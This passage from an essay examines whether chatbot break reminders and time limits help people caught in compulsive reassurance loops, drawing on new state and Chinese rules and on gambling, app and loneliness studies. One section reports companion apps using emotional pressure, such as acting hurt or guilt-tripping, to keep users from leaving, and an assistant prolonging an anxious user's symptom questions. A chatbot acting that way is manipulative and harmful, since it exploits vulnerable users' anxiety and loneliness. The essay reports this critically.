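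California may require neither a break reminder nor a time limit for minors in the first half of 2027. The new law deletes the old reminder requirement without giving a later date for the deletion, and California bills usually take effect on 1 January, but the new time limits don't start until 1 July.

In China, the draft rules also required companies to provide a convenient way to exit and not to obstruct people from leaving, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The regulators issued final rules on 10 April 2026, which came into force on 15 July. They apply to public services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). An assistant that answers practical questions about stoves might fall outside that definition, even if someone uses it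 compulsively.

Some provisions that protect children's privacy could make compulsive repetition harder to detect. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a further law on chatbots for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not use what a minor has told it about their health or personal life in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. A system that detected a girl asking about the same mole on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday might break this rule. California's new law also turns off memory between conversations by default for minors, except for information needed to keep the child safe.

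### Whether reminders and time limits change behaviour

No published trial seems to have tested break reminders or time limits in a chatbot. Researchers have studied them in gambling, phone apps and games, with very mixed results.

One gambling website began showing a pop-up message to people who had played 1,000 online slot games in a row. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) compared about 4,200 sessions of that length from before the change with about as many from after it. Five of the earlier sessions ended immediately after the thousandth game, compared with 45 of the later ones. Despite this ninefold increase, players continued in about 99% of the later sessions.

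Auer and Griffiths (2015) then studied a fuller message, which told players that few people play for so long and that a break often helps. With this message, the share who stopped rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. Both studies compared different periods, so other changes on the site could have contributed. Still, these players resemble people in a reassurance loop more closely than the average phone user does, and hardly any of them stopped.

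TikTok's reminder for teenagers had a similarly small effect. In 2024, NPR reported on internal company documents showing that a default prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107.

Limits that people choose for themselves seem to work better. In *Digital Addiction*, a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some participants an app for setting their own daily time limits. The app reduced their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The participants were adults who had volunteered for a study of phone use, so the comparison with TikTok's teenagers is only rough.

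Adding friction when someone opens an app may also help. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that imposes a short pause before a chosen app opens, then lets the person continue or back out. People backed out about 36% of the time. After six weeks, they tried to open those apps 37% less often than in the first week. The field study had no control group, and people who install such an app already want to cut down. But in a separate experiment, the option to back out and the delay both helped, while a message encouraging people to think about their choice did not.

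For the woman with the stove, this would mean a pause before the chatbot opens rather than a reminder after an hour of questions. The pause would come while she was still deciding whether to ask, but it would also come whenever she needed help with work.

Strict limits don't necessarily reduce use either. In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. Their data didn't include players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. Children may also have used adults' accounts, which could be a way around California's limits too.

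These studies all measured how much people used a product, so they don't show whether someone who stops at a limit becomes less anxious or takes the same worry somewhere else.

### Heavy use and loneliness

A four-week study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gives a reason to limit time with chatbots. Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

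People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier on average. They were also more emotionally dependent on it, showed more signs of problematic use, and socialised less with other people. This held across all versions and types of conversation.

This result is correlational, even though the study was a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned who got a voice and who was given personal topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Some may have talked more because they were becoming lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps only partly, because it can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week.

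The differences between the assigned groups do support causal conclusions, but they were smaller. People given personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend less on the chatbot.

A trial that showed break reminders to a random half of users could test more directly whether time spent with a chatbot makes people lonelier. If that half used the chatbot less and also became less lonely than the rest, it would be hard to argue that the link exists only because lonely people use chatbots more. The reminders would have to reduce use noticeably, though, and the gambling and TikTok results suggest that a simple pop-up might not.

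### Apps that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps instead pressure users to stay when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In roughly four in ten, the chatbot responded with emotional pressure, such as acting hurt, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, or carrying on as though they hadn't said goodbye.

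The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as a neutral reply did. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. Some replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app, which gives companies a reason to avoid those replies.

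These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the MIT and OpenAI result on usage, because each person received a randomly chosen farewell. They show that the last reply can affect how long a conversation lasts, but not that this makes anyone more anxious. The participants also weren't people with OCD.

General-purpose assistants can prolong conversations without emotional pressure, as GPT-5.4 did when it offered to go through the symptoms of the 21-year-old who feared ALS.

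A new California law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to return frequently. A new New York law prohibits emotional appeals to minors. For adults, removing such replies would be easier to justify than a time limit, because anyone who wants to stay still can.

### What a clock can't measure

A reminder after two hours would interrupt a programmer who spends four hours with a chatbot fixing a series of different errors. It would come too late for the man with the blood-pressure monitor, who took more than 30 readings in half an hour.

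The woman's fifty questions might not take long either. At half a minute each, they would take 25 minutes. At that pace, a 17-year-old in California in late 2027 could ask 120 questions before reaching the session limit, and another 120 later the same day. A limit short enough to affect the woman would also cut off a student halfway through an essay.

Counting messages instead of minutes has the same weakness. The programmer may send more messages than she does, and Microsoft's five-turn limit would have stopped both of them whatever they were asking. A timer could work alongside software that detects repetition, for example by showing a reminder earlier when several messages express the same doubt, but this combination would still have the software's errors and privacy problems.

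A session limit has one advantage over a tired partner, because it stays in place however desperately the woman asks. It loses that advantage if she can reset it with a click.

She may also adapt to the limit. With only five turns left, she might spend a long time writing each question so that it covers every way the stove could be on. She would then send fewer messages but spend more time worrying about the stove.

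### Stopping in the middle of a worry

Some people will reach a limit just after typing a frightened question. A patient in treatment has at least agreed beforehand to go without reassurance, but a sudden message that the session is over gives the woman no such preparation. If her last message was about a smell of gas, she might take the silence as a sign that something is wrong.

The danger is greater for someone who is thinking about suicide. Anthropic therefore instructs its model not to end a chat with a person at imminent risk, but this depends on the model noticing the risk. A simple timer can't make that exception. California's new law requires companies to refer children in crisis to services such as a suicide hotline, but its time limits contain no exception for a child who reaches the one-hour limit while describing suicidal thoughts. A company could meet both requirements by keeping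 the referral available after ordinary chat has stopped.

Advance notice would make an ending less abrupt for everyone else. The chatbot could show the remaining time from the start and use its last reply to help the woman decide what to do next, such as starting her first task at work. That reply would also need to avoid reassuring her about the stove again, because she might start waiting for a final assurance before every cutoff.
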